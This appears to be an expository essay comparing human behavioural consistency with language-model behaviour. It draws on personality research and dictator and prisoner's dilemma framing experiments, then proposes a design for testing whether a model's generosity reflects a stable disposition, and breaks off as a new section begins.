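| Person | Minutes of talk per hour at a party | Minutes of talk per hour in a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 50 | 20 |
| Emil | 45 | 15 |
| Fay | 40 | 10 |
| Gus | 35 | 5 |

Everybody talks for 30 minutes less in the queue than at the party. The correlation between the setting and the amount of talk is 0.94, so the setting has a very strong effect. But people rank in the same order in both places, and the correlation between their talking times at the party and in the queue is 1, so they are also perfectly consistent relative to one another. Both correlations are needed to see this, because the first alone would suggest that personality hardly matters here, and the second is unaffected by how much more everyone talks at the party.

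### Moment to moment and week to week

*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes a way to study how people behave across the many unassigned situations of an ordinary day. Participants carry an electronic device for a few weeks and, several times a day, rate from 1 to 7 how well their current behaviour fits each of five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. For each trait, a participant's ratings form a distribution that shows how often he or she acted at each level.

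William Fleeson found that these distributions were wide. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other. It varied about as much as the person's emotions did, although most people think of emotions as passing and traits as permanent. When Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher later pooled 15 studies of this kind, they again found more variation within participants than between them. According to *How Stable, Really?*, a discussion of how to study such fluctuations, they concluded that a typical individual regularly shows most levels of most personality states.

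But each person's average behaviour changed little from week to week. When Fleeson averaged each participant's ratings within each week, the averages from different weeks correlated at around 0.9, which he places among the highest correlations in psychology. He concludes that both sides of the person-situation debate were right, the situationists about momentary behaviour and the trait psychologists about averages.

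The intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation that lies between persons, summarises both findings in one number. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which it ranged from 0.18 to 0.33 for momentary ratings of the five traits, so 67% to 82% of the variation was within persons. In the paper's own daily-life sample of 1,596 people, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.58, so about half of the variation was within persons. Because these ranges differ so much, no single value is a reliable human figure. Of the five traits, extraversion usually varies most from moment to moment, while agreeableness is relatively steady.

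The Spearman-Brown formula shows that an intraclass correlation of 0.25 is compatible with weekly averages that correlate at 0.9. The intraclass correlation is also the correlation we would expect between two randomly chosen moments from each person's life. With five ratings a day for a week, the number of ratings averaged, k, is 35, and 35 × 0.25 / (1 + 34 × 0.25) is 0.92. Fleeson's very stable averages are therefore about what we should expect if people vary a lot around fixed centres and we observe each person many times.

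Questionnaires also predict people's average behaviour better than their behaviour at a single moment. In the studies that Fleeson and Gallagher pooled, people's scores on an extraversion questionnaire correlated at 0.18 with how extraverted they acted at a single moment and at 0.42 with their average over many moments.

Three qualifications apply. First, people rated themselves, and someone who thinks of herself as outgoing may rate a quiet lunch as more extraverted than an observer would, which would make her averages look steadier than her behaviour. Second, a person's weeks resemble each other. A clerk who works in the same office with the same colleagues could have the same average each week because of the office rather than anything about the clerk. Third, people can interpret the same situation differently, as when one commuter in a traffic jam feels trapped while another enjoys the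 music. To separate situations from interpretations, Bauditz and her colleagues had 189 participants join six standardised online group sessions, so that everybody encountered roughly the same situations. Behaviour still varied with how participants perceived each session. In the daily-life sample, some of the links between perception and behaviour strengthened, weakened or reversed depending on who people were with, where they were and what they were doing.

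Third, the intraclass correlation counts every change in a person's behaviour as variation within persons, including changes that everybody makes together. In the example of the party and the queue, only 12 percent of the variation lies between the four people, although their ranking never changes. If we first subtract the average for each setting, so that we compare each person with the others in the same place, the share rises to 100 percent. Researchers who report a low intraclass correlation should therefore say whether they first removed the average effect of the situation. If they didn't, the low figure may only reflect a change that everybody makes, such as talking less in queues than at parties.

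Real people's rankings are much less stable than those of Dora and her friends. Funder expects the most talkative party guest to still be the most talkative in the queue, but Fleeson draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Mischel's figures, that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. With a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4, the most talkative of ten guests is more likely than any other guest to be the most talkative in the seminar, but one of the other nine probably will be. These correlations fit Fleeson's conclusion better, at least for single occasions.

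### If-then patterns

Averages leave out how much a person's behaviour varies, and the other measures treat this variation as noise. Fleeson found that people differ reliably in how variable their behaviour is, but left open whether high variability reflects flexibility or incoherence. One way to find out is to check whether a person's pattern of variation repeats.

Mischel and his colleague Yuichi Shoda proposed that it does. In their account, personality is a network of thoughts and feelings that links features of a situation to behaviour, so two people with different networks can respond to the same change in opposite ways. Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) tested this at a residential summer camp for children. Observers recorded what each child did in several recurring situations, such as being teased by another child, being approached by another child in a friendly way or being warned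 by an adult.

To find a child's if-then pattern, a researcher subtracts the average for all the children in each situation. If almost every child gets angrier when teased than when praised, that difference isn't distinctive of any one child. The remainder shows in which situations this child is more or less aggressive than the others. The researcher then divides the occasions into two halves and checks whether the child's pattern is similar in both. Shoda and his co-authors found that these patterns were fairly stable for many children, and more so for some kinds of behaviour than others. A child can have a stable pattern even if he is no more aggressive than average overall.

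In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) did a similar calculation for survey answers. To judge whether a language model can predict a person's answers from a description of that person, they first needed to know how predictable the answers were. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions in four rounds. The last round repeated some of the earlier questions, typically about four weeks later. Ahn, Mao and Lee analysed 49 of the repeated questions.

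They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the average answer to each question, which left how far each person was above or below the average. Then they divided the variance in these deviations into parts:

- 38.8 percent was noise, the part that changed between the first answer and the second.
- 61.2 percent was stable signal, the part that the two answers shared. Of these 61.2 percentage points, 6.4 belonged to the person's overall level, a tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people to most questions.
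- The other 54.8 points belonged to the person-by-question pattern, the lasting tendency to be above average on some particular questions and below average on others. Their example is somebody who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro.

These shares imply that a person's deviation on a question correlates at about 0.61 with their deviation on the same question four weeks later, but at only about 0.06 with their deviation on another question. People were therefore far more stable over time than they were consistent across questions. A person's pattern of deviations across questions accounted for 55.7 percent of the variance on ten questions about support for policies and 49.7 percent on 29 questions outside that task, so the pattern wasn't confined to politics.

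The 6.4 points are not evidence that broad traits barely exist, because the questions covered many subjects and a high answer to one has no particular connection with a high answer to another. A test of generosity would use related questions, all scored in the same direction, so a person's overall level would probably account for a larger share. Part of the 6.4 points may also reflect a habit of choosing high numbers, which is hardly the kind of trait that interested Mischel.

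The result shows that a general description of a person misses most of what is stable in that person's answers. The language model, which received descriptions based on demographics, personality measures and earlier survey records, recovered only about a tenth of the person-by-question pattern, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of it.

Survey answers are only partly comparable with conduct. People can say they would share money without giving any up, and many of those who cheated in Hartshorne and May's tests would presumably have described themselves as honest. A survey can also repeat a question word for word, whereas a real situation, such as a stranger dropping papers, never recurs exactly. People who remember their first answer may simply repeat it. Both effects make answers look more stable than conduct would be. Carelessness has the opposite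 effect, because misreading a question on one occasion adds noise unrelated to character. Survey answers are still the closest human match for a model's answers to a questionnaire, since both involve responding to text with little at stake. They are a much poorer match for claims about what a model would do with other people's money.

### Baseline figures

These figures measure different things, so a result for a language model can be compared only with a row that measures the same thing. The third row is calculated from the first, and the rest come from data.

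| Human figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 0.20 | Correlation between children's honesty on one test and on another (observed single acts) |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Usual upper limit on correlations between a trait score and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations |
| 0.83 | Reliability of a 20-act average when single acts correlate at 0.20 |
| About 0.9 | Correlation between a person's average self-rated behaviour in one week and in another |
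| 0.18 to 0.33 in earlier work, 0.48 to 0.58 in a 2026 sample | Intraclass correlation of momentary self-ratings: the share of variation that lies between persons |
| 0.21 | Average effect in social psychology, most relevant to how far a situation shifts a group |
| 61.2 percent | Share of variance in survey answers that persists over about four weeks, after removing each question's average |
| 54.8 and 6.4 points | Parts of that 61.2 percent that belong to the person-by-question pattern and to the person's overall level |

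## How far people's fairness depends on context

The closest human comparison for a language model dividing ten dollars is a person doing the same task. Economists have run this experiment and similar ones for decades, usually changing one detail and observing each player once. Fewer studies follow the same players from one game to another, or test them again months later, to see whether generous players stay generous.

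### What dictators give

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled more than a hundred dictator game experiments from 25 years and found that dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money on average, though few gave close to that share. About 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave everything. The 64 percent who gave something gave about 44 percent on average (28.3 / 0.64), which is not far from an equal split.

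A model that always gave 28 percent would therefore match the human average but behave like hardly any human. Most of the models tested in *Benevolent Dictators* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) centred on an equal split, which is more generous than the average person but is also what a sizeable minority of people choose. A tester should compare the whole distribution of gifts with the human one, not just the means.

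Some of the spread in people's giving comes from differences between the experiments. Experiments differ in details they weren't designed to test, such as the size of the sum, and Engel had enough of them to estimate the effect of each detail with regressions that held the others constant. People tend to give away a smaller share of larger sums, for example. Other economists later found errors in the data behind these regressions, including standard deviations entered as standard errors, so the 28 percent average is probably more reliable than the estimate for any single detail.

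### Adding an option, hiding the choice

John List (2007) gave both players $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to divide. In this version 71 percent of dictators gave something. List then told other dictators that they could also take $1 from the recipient, and only 35 percent gave anything. When dictators could take up to $5, about 10 percent gave, and the average dictator took about $2.50. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) ran similar experiments and also found that people gave less when they could take.

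The option to take money left every old option in place, so a dictator who wanted to give a dollar still could. Adding it should change the choice only of someone who prefers taking to giving but giving to doing neither, which is an odd set of preferences. More likely, the option changed how keeping the money looked. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the meanest choice available. Once taking is possible, a dictator who gives nothing has at least refrained from taking. Engel's meta-analysis had reported no significant effect of a take option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) traced this to how the option was coded. They confirmed most of Engel's other results and found that the option clearly lowers giving.

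Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe, Vernon Smith and Keith Shachat (1994) tested how much people give in the dictator game when not even the experimenter can know what they did. Most dictators received an envelope holding ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. In private, they kept the bills they wanted and replaced them with slips, so every sealed envelope was equally thick. A few dictators received envelopes with only slips, so an envelope returned without money didn't prove that a dictator had kept any. Nearly two thirds of the dictators left nothing. Across experiments of this kind, hiding the choice from the experimenter cuts giving by about half.

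Secrecy gives people no moral reason to share less, since the recipient is just as poor either way. But it does let them be selfish without anyone thinking badly of them, so it isn't a trivial influence like the dime in the pay phone. If we distinguish morally irrelevant details from weak temptations, the envelope results are better evidence that people care about appearances than that their conduct is erratic.

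Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let dictators avoid knowing how their choice would affect the recipient. In the plain version, a dictator chose between $6 for herself with $1 for the recipient, and $5 for each. About 74 percent chose the equal split. In the other version, she saw that she would get $6 or $5, but not what the recipient would get. A coin toss had decided whether the recipient's payments were the same as before or swapped, which would make the $6 option better for both players. She could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44 percent of dictators didn't. When the payments were the same as before, only about 38 percent chose the equal split.

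If the groups were alike, at least a third of these people (74 − 38 = 36 points) would be fair when shown the recipient's loss but not when they have to click to see it. The samples were small, and the 38 percent comes from only 16 dictators. Still, unlike a test with full information, this kind of experiment can detect when a person or a model responds properly to a reason it has been given but makes no effort to find out whether the reason exists.

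Some changes in context do give people a reason to act differently, and people respond strongly to several of them. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman (1996) kept the dictators anonymous and changed only the recipient. An unknown student received about 10 percent of the money on average, and the American Red Cross about 30 percent. When Todd Cherry and his colleagues (2002) had some dictators earn the money by answering exam questions, the share who gave nothing rose from under 20 percent to more than 70 percent. People may disagree about how much someone may keep because she worked for it, but most would openly accept the work as a reason.

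Pictures of eyes are at the other extreme, because a drawing gives people no sensible reason to be more generous. Haley and Fessler (2005) found that dictators gave more when stylised eyes appeared on the computer screen, and *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* still cites this result among the effects of environmental cues. However, two meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues (2017) found no reliable effect of such pictures on generosity. Like the dime study, the eyes result is therefore among the weakest evidence that trivial details decide how people behave, despite being among the most striking.

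### The Wall Street Game

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the prisoner's dilemma rather than the dictator game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, each might get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

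Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had 48 Stanford undergraduates play seven rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. They told half the players that it was called the Community Game and the other half that it was called the Wall Street Game. The payoffs were identical, but 67 percent cooperated under the first name and 33 percent under the second. A second experiment, in Hebrew with Israeli air force pilots, also found a large gap.

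Before the games, residential assistants in the students' dormitories at Stanford and the pilots' instructors in Israel predicted what the players they knew would do. Their predictions did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected. The raters also underestimated the effect of the game's name. When asked to predict again for the other name, they shifted their estimates by 15 to 20 percentage points, according to a reader's summary of the paper, while first-round cooperation differed by 30 to 40 points or more.

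The samples are too small for these results to show that only the situation matters. With 24 Stanford players under each name, a difference of 33 points has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. The finding that reputation didn't predict players' choices is even weaker evidence. In a sample of 48, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be distinguishable from chance. Single acts of honesty correlated at only about 0.20 in Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, so even if an acquaintance's opinion predicted a single choice as well as we should expect any knowledge of character to, the experiment would probably have missed it.

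Later experiments with names found smaller effects. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists them, and those that compared a friendly name with a less friendly one are below. Some used a public goods game, in which several players each decide how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter then enlarges and divides equally among them.

| Names compared | Game | Players | Difference in cooperation or contributions |
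|---|---|---|---|
| Community, Wall Street (2004) | Prisoner's dilemma | 48 | +34.6 points |
| Community, Stock Market (2012) | Prisoner's dilemma | 448 | +18.5 points |
| Community, Stock Exchange (2020) | Prisoner's dilemma | 204 | +10.7 points |
| Community, Banker (2015) | Prisoner's dilemma | 52 | −8.9 points |
| Teamwork, Paying Taxes (2014) | Public goods | 528 | +8.7 points |
| Community, Stock Exchange (2009) | Public goods | 93 | −0.5 points |

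The average of the four prisoner's dilemma results, weighted by number of players, is between 15 and 16 points. That is less than half the famous figure and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, somewhat below the average effect in social psychology. The raters' guess of 15 to 20 points was far too low for the experiments they were asked about, but it was close to the effect a game's name seems to have in general.

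Calling a game the Community Game can even reduce cooperation. Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024), in *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, studied groups in which one player contributes to the common fund before the others. Contributions were lowest when the experimenters called the game the Community Game and called that player a "first mover" rather than a "leader". A tester who marks down a model for not cooperating more in a Community Game would be applying a standard that people don't reliably meet.

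### Why a name matters

Many people will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect the other player to, and would feel foolish doing so otherwise. The game's name could therefore affect whether they cooperate by changing what they expect from the other player, without changing what they want.

Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), who ran the experiment with 448 players, tested whether the word "Community" made people want to cooperate. They had one player move first and let the other see that move before replying, so the second player didn't have to guess. If the word made people want to cooperate, it should still have affected the game, but the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own choice. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), an earlier version of Cartwright and Drouvelis's paper, contributions were higher under the Wall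 Street name, but this difference also disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected of one another.

The dictator game offers another check, because the dictator doesn't have to predict anyone else's move. *Investigating Dishonesty* reports that Dreber and colleagues found no effect of different labels on dictators' behavior. So a game's name seems to matter most when it gives players information about other people. This makes the name "Wall Street Game" a poor example of a morally irrelevant feature. A player who cooperates less because she expects to be exploited has a reason she could give openly, even if one word in the instructions is weak evidence for that expectation.

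Expectations don't fully explain the effect of context. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs* reports an experiment in which 188 people in Zurich played public goods games under the names Community, Wall Street and Environment, or under no special name. Each person first answered 15 questions about dividing money with a stranger, which gave a score for how much weight they put on someone else's payoff. The names made no difference to contributions in a single round, but over ten rounds people contributed more under the Community name than under Wall Street. The scores predicted contributions best in the Community version, while players in the Wall Street version seemed to disregard the preferences they had just shown.

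If that result holds up, context can change how much individual character shows, as well as raise or lower everybody's cooperation. The same people would then produce a high intraclass correlation under one name and a low one under another, so whether they look consistent would depend partly on which name the experimenter chose.

### Following the same people

Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who paid to benefit others in one game, such as the dictator game, tended to do so in other games too. Their choices also correlated with how cooperative they said they were and with how much they helped in a task that took real effort. The correlations were just as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. The researchers concluded that people have a general and lasting inclination to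 give something up to benefit others, which they named the cooperative phenotype.

This inclination did not extend to enforcing norms. Players who cooperated were no more likely than others to pay to punish someone who broke one. Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues (2012) similarly found that people who rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game were no more generous or trustworthy than others in the dictator, trust and prisoner's dilemma games. Giving money away and refusing a bad offer seem to come from different dispositions, even though both look like a love of fairness. So if a model gives generously but accepts insulting offers, that isn't evidence that it is less consistent than people.

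The inclination also shows more clearly in some settings than others. *Who cooperates in repeated games* compared how much people gave in a dictator game with how they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating now can earn cooperation later. Giving predicted cooperation when even a patient player would lose by cooperating, but not when such a player could gain from it. When selfish and generous people have the same reason to cooperate, an observer can't distinguish them by their conduct.

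Jeannette Brosig, Thomas Riechmann and Joachim Weimann (2007) found less stability when they had the same people play dictator games and prisoner's dilemmas at several points in time. Generosity declined from one wave to the next, and only the strictly selfish players behaved consistently over time. Most players were also much less consistent across the two kinds of game than within either. These results may differ from those of Peysakhovich and his colleagues partly because of the measures used, since a correlation doesn't reflect a decline that everybody shares. Repeating the same laboratory games may also teach people to treat them as puzzles about money. Even so, it would be rash to base the human baseline only on the study that found more stability.

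People's behaviour in laboratory games is somewhat related to their behaviour outside the laboratory. *Who cooperates in repeated games* reports that the amount people give in the dictator game correlates with their donations to charity and with whether they return money from a misaddressed envelope that reaches them months or years later. Participants who open a stray letter that long afterwards are unlikely to think of the experiment, so the envelope result is good evidence that the games measure something lasting.

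Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) found only a weak connection between how people behave in economic games and how they behave outside them. They had people play several standard games, then staged ordinary-looking requests, such as to help carry boxes or give to a charity. They also asked about past good deeds. How people played explained little about their responses to the requests or the good deeds they reported. In a review of earlier studies, the two researchers found an average correlation of about 0.14 between behavior in games and in the field. At that level, the more generous of two randomly chosen players will also be the more helpful one outside the game about 54 percent of the time.

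That is a little lower than the correlation between two of Hartshorne and May's tests, which also compared single acts. Averages over many games and requests would presumably correlate more strongly. A single game is not enough to predict how a person will treat customers, and the same is true of a model, for which there is less evidence of any link between games and real tasks.

### Preferences made up on the spot, or a stable wish to follow norms

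One reading of this record comes from psychologists such as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who have argued that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one, and then construct it from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, a player in the dictator game has no fixed concern for strangers for the game to reveal. Adding the option to take a dollar changes her choice because she constructs her preference partly from the options she is given.

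Economists who study norms propose instead that people have a fairly stable wish to do what others consider appropriate, and that the context changes what that is. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, set out a simple version of this theory. A person who gives c, when the norm asks for c\*, gets the satisfaction

x − γ(c\* − c)²

where x is the money she keeps and γ is how strongly she wants to follow the norm. Falling short carries a psychological cost that grows with the square of the shortfall, so giving two dollars too little is four times as bad as giving one dollar too little. If she gives as much as the norm asks or more, the second term drops out and only the money counts.

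A dictator who has ten dollars and gives away c keeps x = 10 − c. Giving one more dollar costs the dictator a dollar and reduces the psychological penalty at a rate of 2γ(c\* − c). The best gift is the amount at which these are equal, c\* − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that number is negative. Three hypothetical players illustrate what happens if the norm falls from five dollars to three, perhaps because the dictator earned the money.

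| Player | Strength of wish to follow the norm (γ) | Gift when the norm is $5 | Gift when the norm is $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.5 | $4 | $2 |
| Ivo | 0.25 | $3 | $1 |
| Jon | 0.125 | $1 | $0 |

The average gift falls from $2.67 to $1, but the players' characters and their order stay the same. The formula is incomplete, because it never has anyone give more than the norm, while about one dictator in twenty gives everything. But it shows how a fixed disposition can produce large changes in behavior.

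One can explain any change in behavior afterwards by saying that the norm must have changed, so Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) measured norms separately. They described every possible choice in a game to people who weren't playing it and asked how socially appropriate each choice was, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The raters earned a bonus only if their answer matched the most common answer among the other raters, which gave them a reason to report what they thought people in general approve of, rather than their own opinion or whatever made them look good.

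Krupka and Weber applied the method to two versions of the dictator game with the same possible outcomes. In the first, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In the second, each player starts with $5 and the dictator can give or take. Raters judged ending with all $10 more harshly when it meant taking the other player's $5. Dictators were more generous in the second version, as the ratings predicted. Niszczota and Antoniou summarize the result as a change in the norm with no change in people's willingness to comply with it.

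However, different people played the two versions, so the comparison shows only that willingness in the group stayed the same. To study individuals, Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) had people guide a figure on a screen past a series of red traffic lights. The rules said to wait for green, but waiting cost money and there was no penalty for walking through. People who waited longer also behaved more generously in other games. Waiting at a pointless red light has nothing to do with kindness, so the link suggests that some apparent generosity is a lasting readiness to follow rules.

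The theory also helps explain some scattered results about labels. *Investigating Dishonesty* contrasts the dictators who ignored labels with those in a study by Chang and colleagues, who described the same choice as a tax to remind American players of the norms that go with being a Democrat or a Republican. This label did change what dictators gave. *Radical framing effects* recounts that when researchers brought a public goods game to the Orma, a people in Kenya, the players recognised it as a "harambee", a local institution for contributing to the group's welfare. They were drawing on what they already knew about how to act in that situation, rather than inventing a preference.

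The explanations differ on whether anything about the person should carry over from one situation to another. If people construct their preferences afresh each time, we have no particular reason to expect generous players in one game to be generous in another four months later, or patience at a red light to predict a gift. These tendencies do carry over, though loosely, which favours the norm-following view. The envelope result is harder to explain this way, because sealing a gift in an envelope cuts giving by about half but presumably doesn't change what people consider appropriate. One could add that people want others to see them following norms, but then γ depends on the audience and is no longer simply a property of the person. The button that reveals the recipient's payoff raises the same problem, unless raters judge selfishness more acceptable when the person doesn't know that payoff.

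The best-supported position is probably that people have lasting differences in how much they care about norms, and that each person also complies less when it is easy to go unnoticed or to avoid learning how their choices affect others. An experimenter could test this by having the same people play in several contexts and having others rate the norms in each. If changes in the ratings predict changes in the players' conduct, and the players rank in roughly the same order of fairness each time, norm-following explains most of the variation. If conduct changes when the ratings don't, something else must explain the change.

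To apply this to a model, we need to know which norm people would hold it to. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate all eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. About half rated the choices of a human dictator, and the rest rated those of a language model that someone had asked to decide for them. Overall, raters judged the model's offers less appropriate than the same offers from a person, though the most common ratings did not change. People may therefore hold a model to a slightly higher standard than the person it decides for, so a model that gives exactly what a person would might still fall short.

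### Manipulations a tester can copy

Each human figure below compares two versions of a game, so a tester needs to run both versions on the model and compare the difference with the human one. The table includes changes that had no reliable effect on people, because a model that reacts to them is less steady than people in at least that respect.

| Change to make | What it did to people | Does it give a reason to act differently? |
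|---|---|---|
| Let the dictator take $1 as well as give | Share who gave fell from 71% to 35% | No, though it changes how keeping the money looks |
| Let the dictator take up to $5 | Share who gave fell from 71% to about 10% | No, for the same reason |
| Hide the choice even from the experimenter | Gifts fell by about half | No, but it removes a cost of selfishness |
| Hide the recipient's payoff behind a free button | Equal splits fell from 74% to about 38% | No |
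| Call a prisoner's dilemma the Community Game instead of a financial name | Cooperation rose by about 15 points on average, with results from −9 to +35 | Some, if it changes what players expect of each other |
| Give a dictator game a different neutral-sounding label | No effect in Dreber and colleagues' experiment | No |
| Put a picture of eyes on the screen | No reliable effect across studies | No |
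| Start both players with $5 instead of giving the dictator $10 | Dictators left the recipient more | Arguably, since taking differs from not giving |
| Replace an unknown student with a charity | Average gift rose from about 10% to about 30% | Yes |
| Have the dictator earn the money | Share who gave nothing rose from under 20% to over 70% | Yes, though people disagree about how much |

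## How to test a model so that it can be compared with people

Running two versions of a game on a model shows how far its behaviour shifts, but it reveals little about whether the model has a character of its own, because that depends on what would count as a different individual, and with a model the tester has to decide this. A fuller test goes roughly in this order:

1. Decide what counts as the person, such as the trained weights or the configured model, and write the decision down before running anything.
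2. Choose situations in which experimenters have already measured how people's behaviour changes.
3. Run every configuration in every situation.
4. Within each combination, reword the instructions without changing their meaning, swap the order of the answers and repeat the runs, to measure noise.
5. Record what the model does, not how it describes itself.
6. Report how far the average moved separately from how the variation divides between persons, situations and the rest.

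The decision about what counts as the person can reverse the conclusion, as an invented example shows.

### One table, two conclusions

An operator tests three system prompts, A, B and C, on one model. Each configured model plays the dictator game many times, with instructions worded in neutral, market or community language. The table shows the average percentage of the money each configured model gives away.

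| System prompt | Neutral wording | Market wording | Community wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 25 | 35 | 30 |

To divide up the variation, the tester subtracts the overall average of 30 from each of the nine percentages, squares the differences and adds them, which gives 2,650. If only the system prompt mattered, every percentage would equal its row's average, so the tester uses the row averages to calculate how much of the total is due to the prompts, and likewise the column averages for the wording.

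| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 3 × (20² + 0² + 20²) = 2,400 | 91% |
| Wording | 3 × (0² + 5² + 5²) = 150 | 6% |
| Interaction of prompt and wording | 2,650 − 2,400 − 150 = 100 | 4% |

The interaction arises because the effect of the wording differs between prompts. Replacing market language with community language adds 10 points under A, 20 under B and nothing under C. If-then patterns would appear in this interaction. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) expresses the same idea with the formula Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where behaviour is a stable level plus a response to the situation plus noise, and then adds a term for how a particular person responds in a particular context.

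If the tester counts each configured model as a person, differences between persons account for 91 percent of the variation, and behaviour looks almost entirely trait-driven. The intraclass correlation, which corrects the sums of squares for the small number of prompts and wordings, is also about 0.90. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.20 to 0.40 for people's momentary behaviour.

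If the tester treats the model's weights as the person instead, all nine percentages belong to one individual, who gives away between 10 and 55 percent depending on the text it is given. Measuring variation between persons requires at least two of them. If a second model gave 4 points more than the first in all nine cells, differences between the two models would account for 72 of a total of 5,372, or about 1 percent, and the same data would now show a model with almost no stable disposition.

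Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on the claim being tested. A bank that plans to deploy a model with one fixed system prompt wants to know whether the model will treat customers alike, so the model with that prompt counts as the person and the customers' messages count as the situations. If a developer advertises a model as fair no matter who deploys it, the operators' prompts also count as situations. A tester who can't tell which claim is at issue should report both results.

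Other researchers have drawn the boundary elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues look for the person inside the network. They compare its activity during high-trait and low-trait responses to the same situation and combine these contrasts over many situations. They then strengthen or weaken the resulting pattern to see whether responses to new situations change as expected. This is a sensible way to search for something the network carries from one situation to another, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's ordinary variation comes from it. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats both the model and the prompt as instruments for measuring a combination of an item and an observation. Under that design, differences between prompts are measurement error, whereas the example above could count them as character.

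The average shift doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. Community wording raises giving by 10 points compared with market wording, whoever the person is. The right human comparison is the dictator game, where Dreber and her colleagues found that labels had no effect, not the prisoner's dilemma, where a friendly name raised cooperation by about 15 points. By the dictator game standard, this invented model is less steady than people, despite its intraclass correlation of 0.90.

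### Crossing configurations with situations

The tests should vary some details that give a reason to act differently, such as whether a gift goes to an unknown student or a charity, and some that don't, such as a label. If only irrelevant details changed, a model that always gave the same amount would pass every test.

Running every configuration in every situation makes it possible to separate the effect of the configuration from the effect of the situation. If the operator had tried prompt A only with market wording and prompt B only with community wording, the gifts would have been 45 and 40 percent, and the two prompts would have seemed to produce almost the same generosity. When the wording is the same, the gifts differ by 15 to 25 percentage points between the prompts.

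A fully crossed design is hard to run with people, who get tired and remember earlier rounds. A tester can start each run of a model from an empty conversation, so the main limit is cost. Testing ten configurations in eight situations, with five rewordings, two answer orders and 20 runs of each combination, takes 16,000 responses.

### Measuring noise

A neutral rewording should change nothing that could matter to the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires every version of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted material, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Changing "divide the money" to "split the money" probably meets this standard, but calling the task the Wall Street Game doesn't, because people may infer from the name how others will play.

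Answer order needs the same treatment, since models often favour an option because of its position in the list. Half the runs should list "keep" before "give", and the other half should list "give" first.

Running the same prompt repeatedly measures the randomness of sampling. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt made up 10.56 to 33.70 percent of all variance. The risk of misjudging a model from one run varied by model, but a single run could easily have made Grok 4.1, a top-ranking model, look average. The shares may be different for a choice about money, where the model has fewer possible answers.

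A test needs more runs than many testers assume. If a model shares the money in about half of its runs, 20 runs of each version give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way on the difference between two versions. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 200 runs of each. The whole interaction in the invented table consists of four deviations of 5 points, so with only a few runs per cell it could easily be noise.

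More runs can't make up for too few situations. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for models on a coding benchmark. If these are the correlations between two runs on the same problem, endless repetition would reduce the sampling variance of a model's average score by 41 percent (1 − 0.59) at the lower figure and by only 5 percent at the higher one. The remaining variance comes from the choice of problems. A tester with a budget for 1,000 responses will usually learn more from 50 rewordings and situations with 20 runs each than from one prompt with 1,000 runs.

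The effects of some choices don't average out at all within a single design. *Hidden Measurement Error* includes the model, the temperature and the scoring method among these choices, and recommends varying them and reporting how the result changes. For example, twenty runs at a temperature of 0.2 show only how steady the model is at that temperature.

The tester should keep the result of each run, not just the average or the most common answer. The tester should also record what the model does, because a model's account of its own generosity can differ a good deal from what it gives. For example, the model could move money between accounts in a simulated ledger, and the tester could read the size of the gift from the ledger.

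### Why published shares disagree

Suppose the operator in the example had never tried prompt C. With only A and B, the same calculation assigns 71 percent of the variation to the prompt, 26 percent to the wording and 3 percent to the interaction. Leaving out one unusually stingy configuration more than quadruples the wording's share, although the other two behave as before. The average shift from market to community wording also rises, from 10 points to 15. Any share of variance therefore depends on the sample of persons and situations as well as on the model.

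Two studies of personas show how far apart the results can be.

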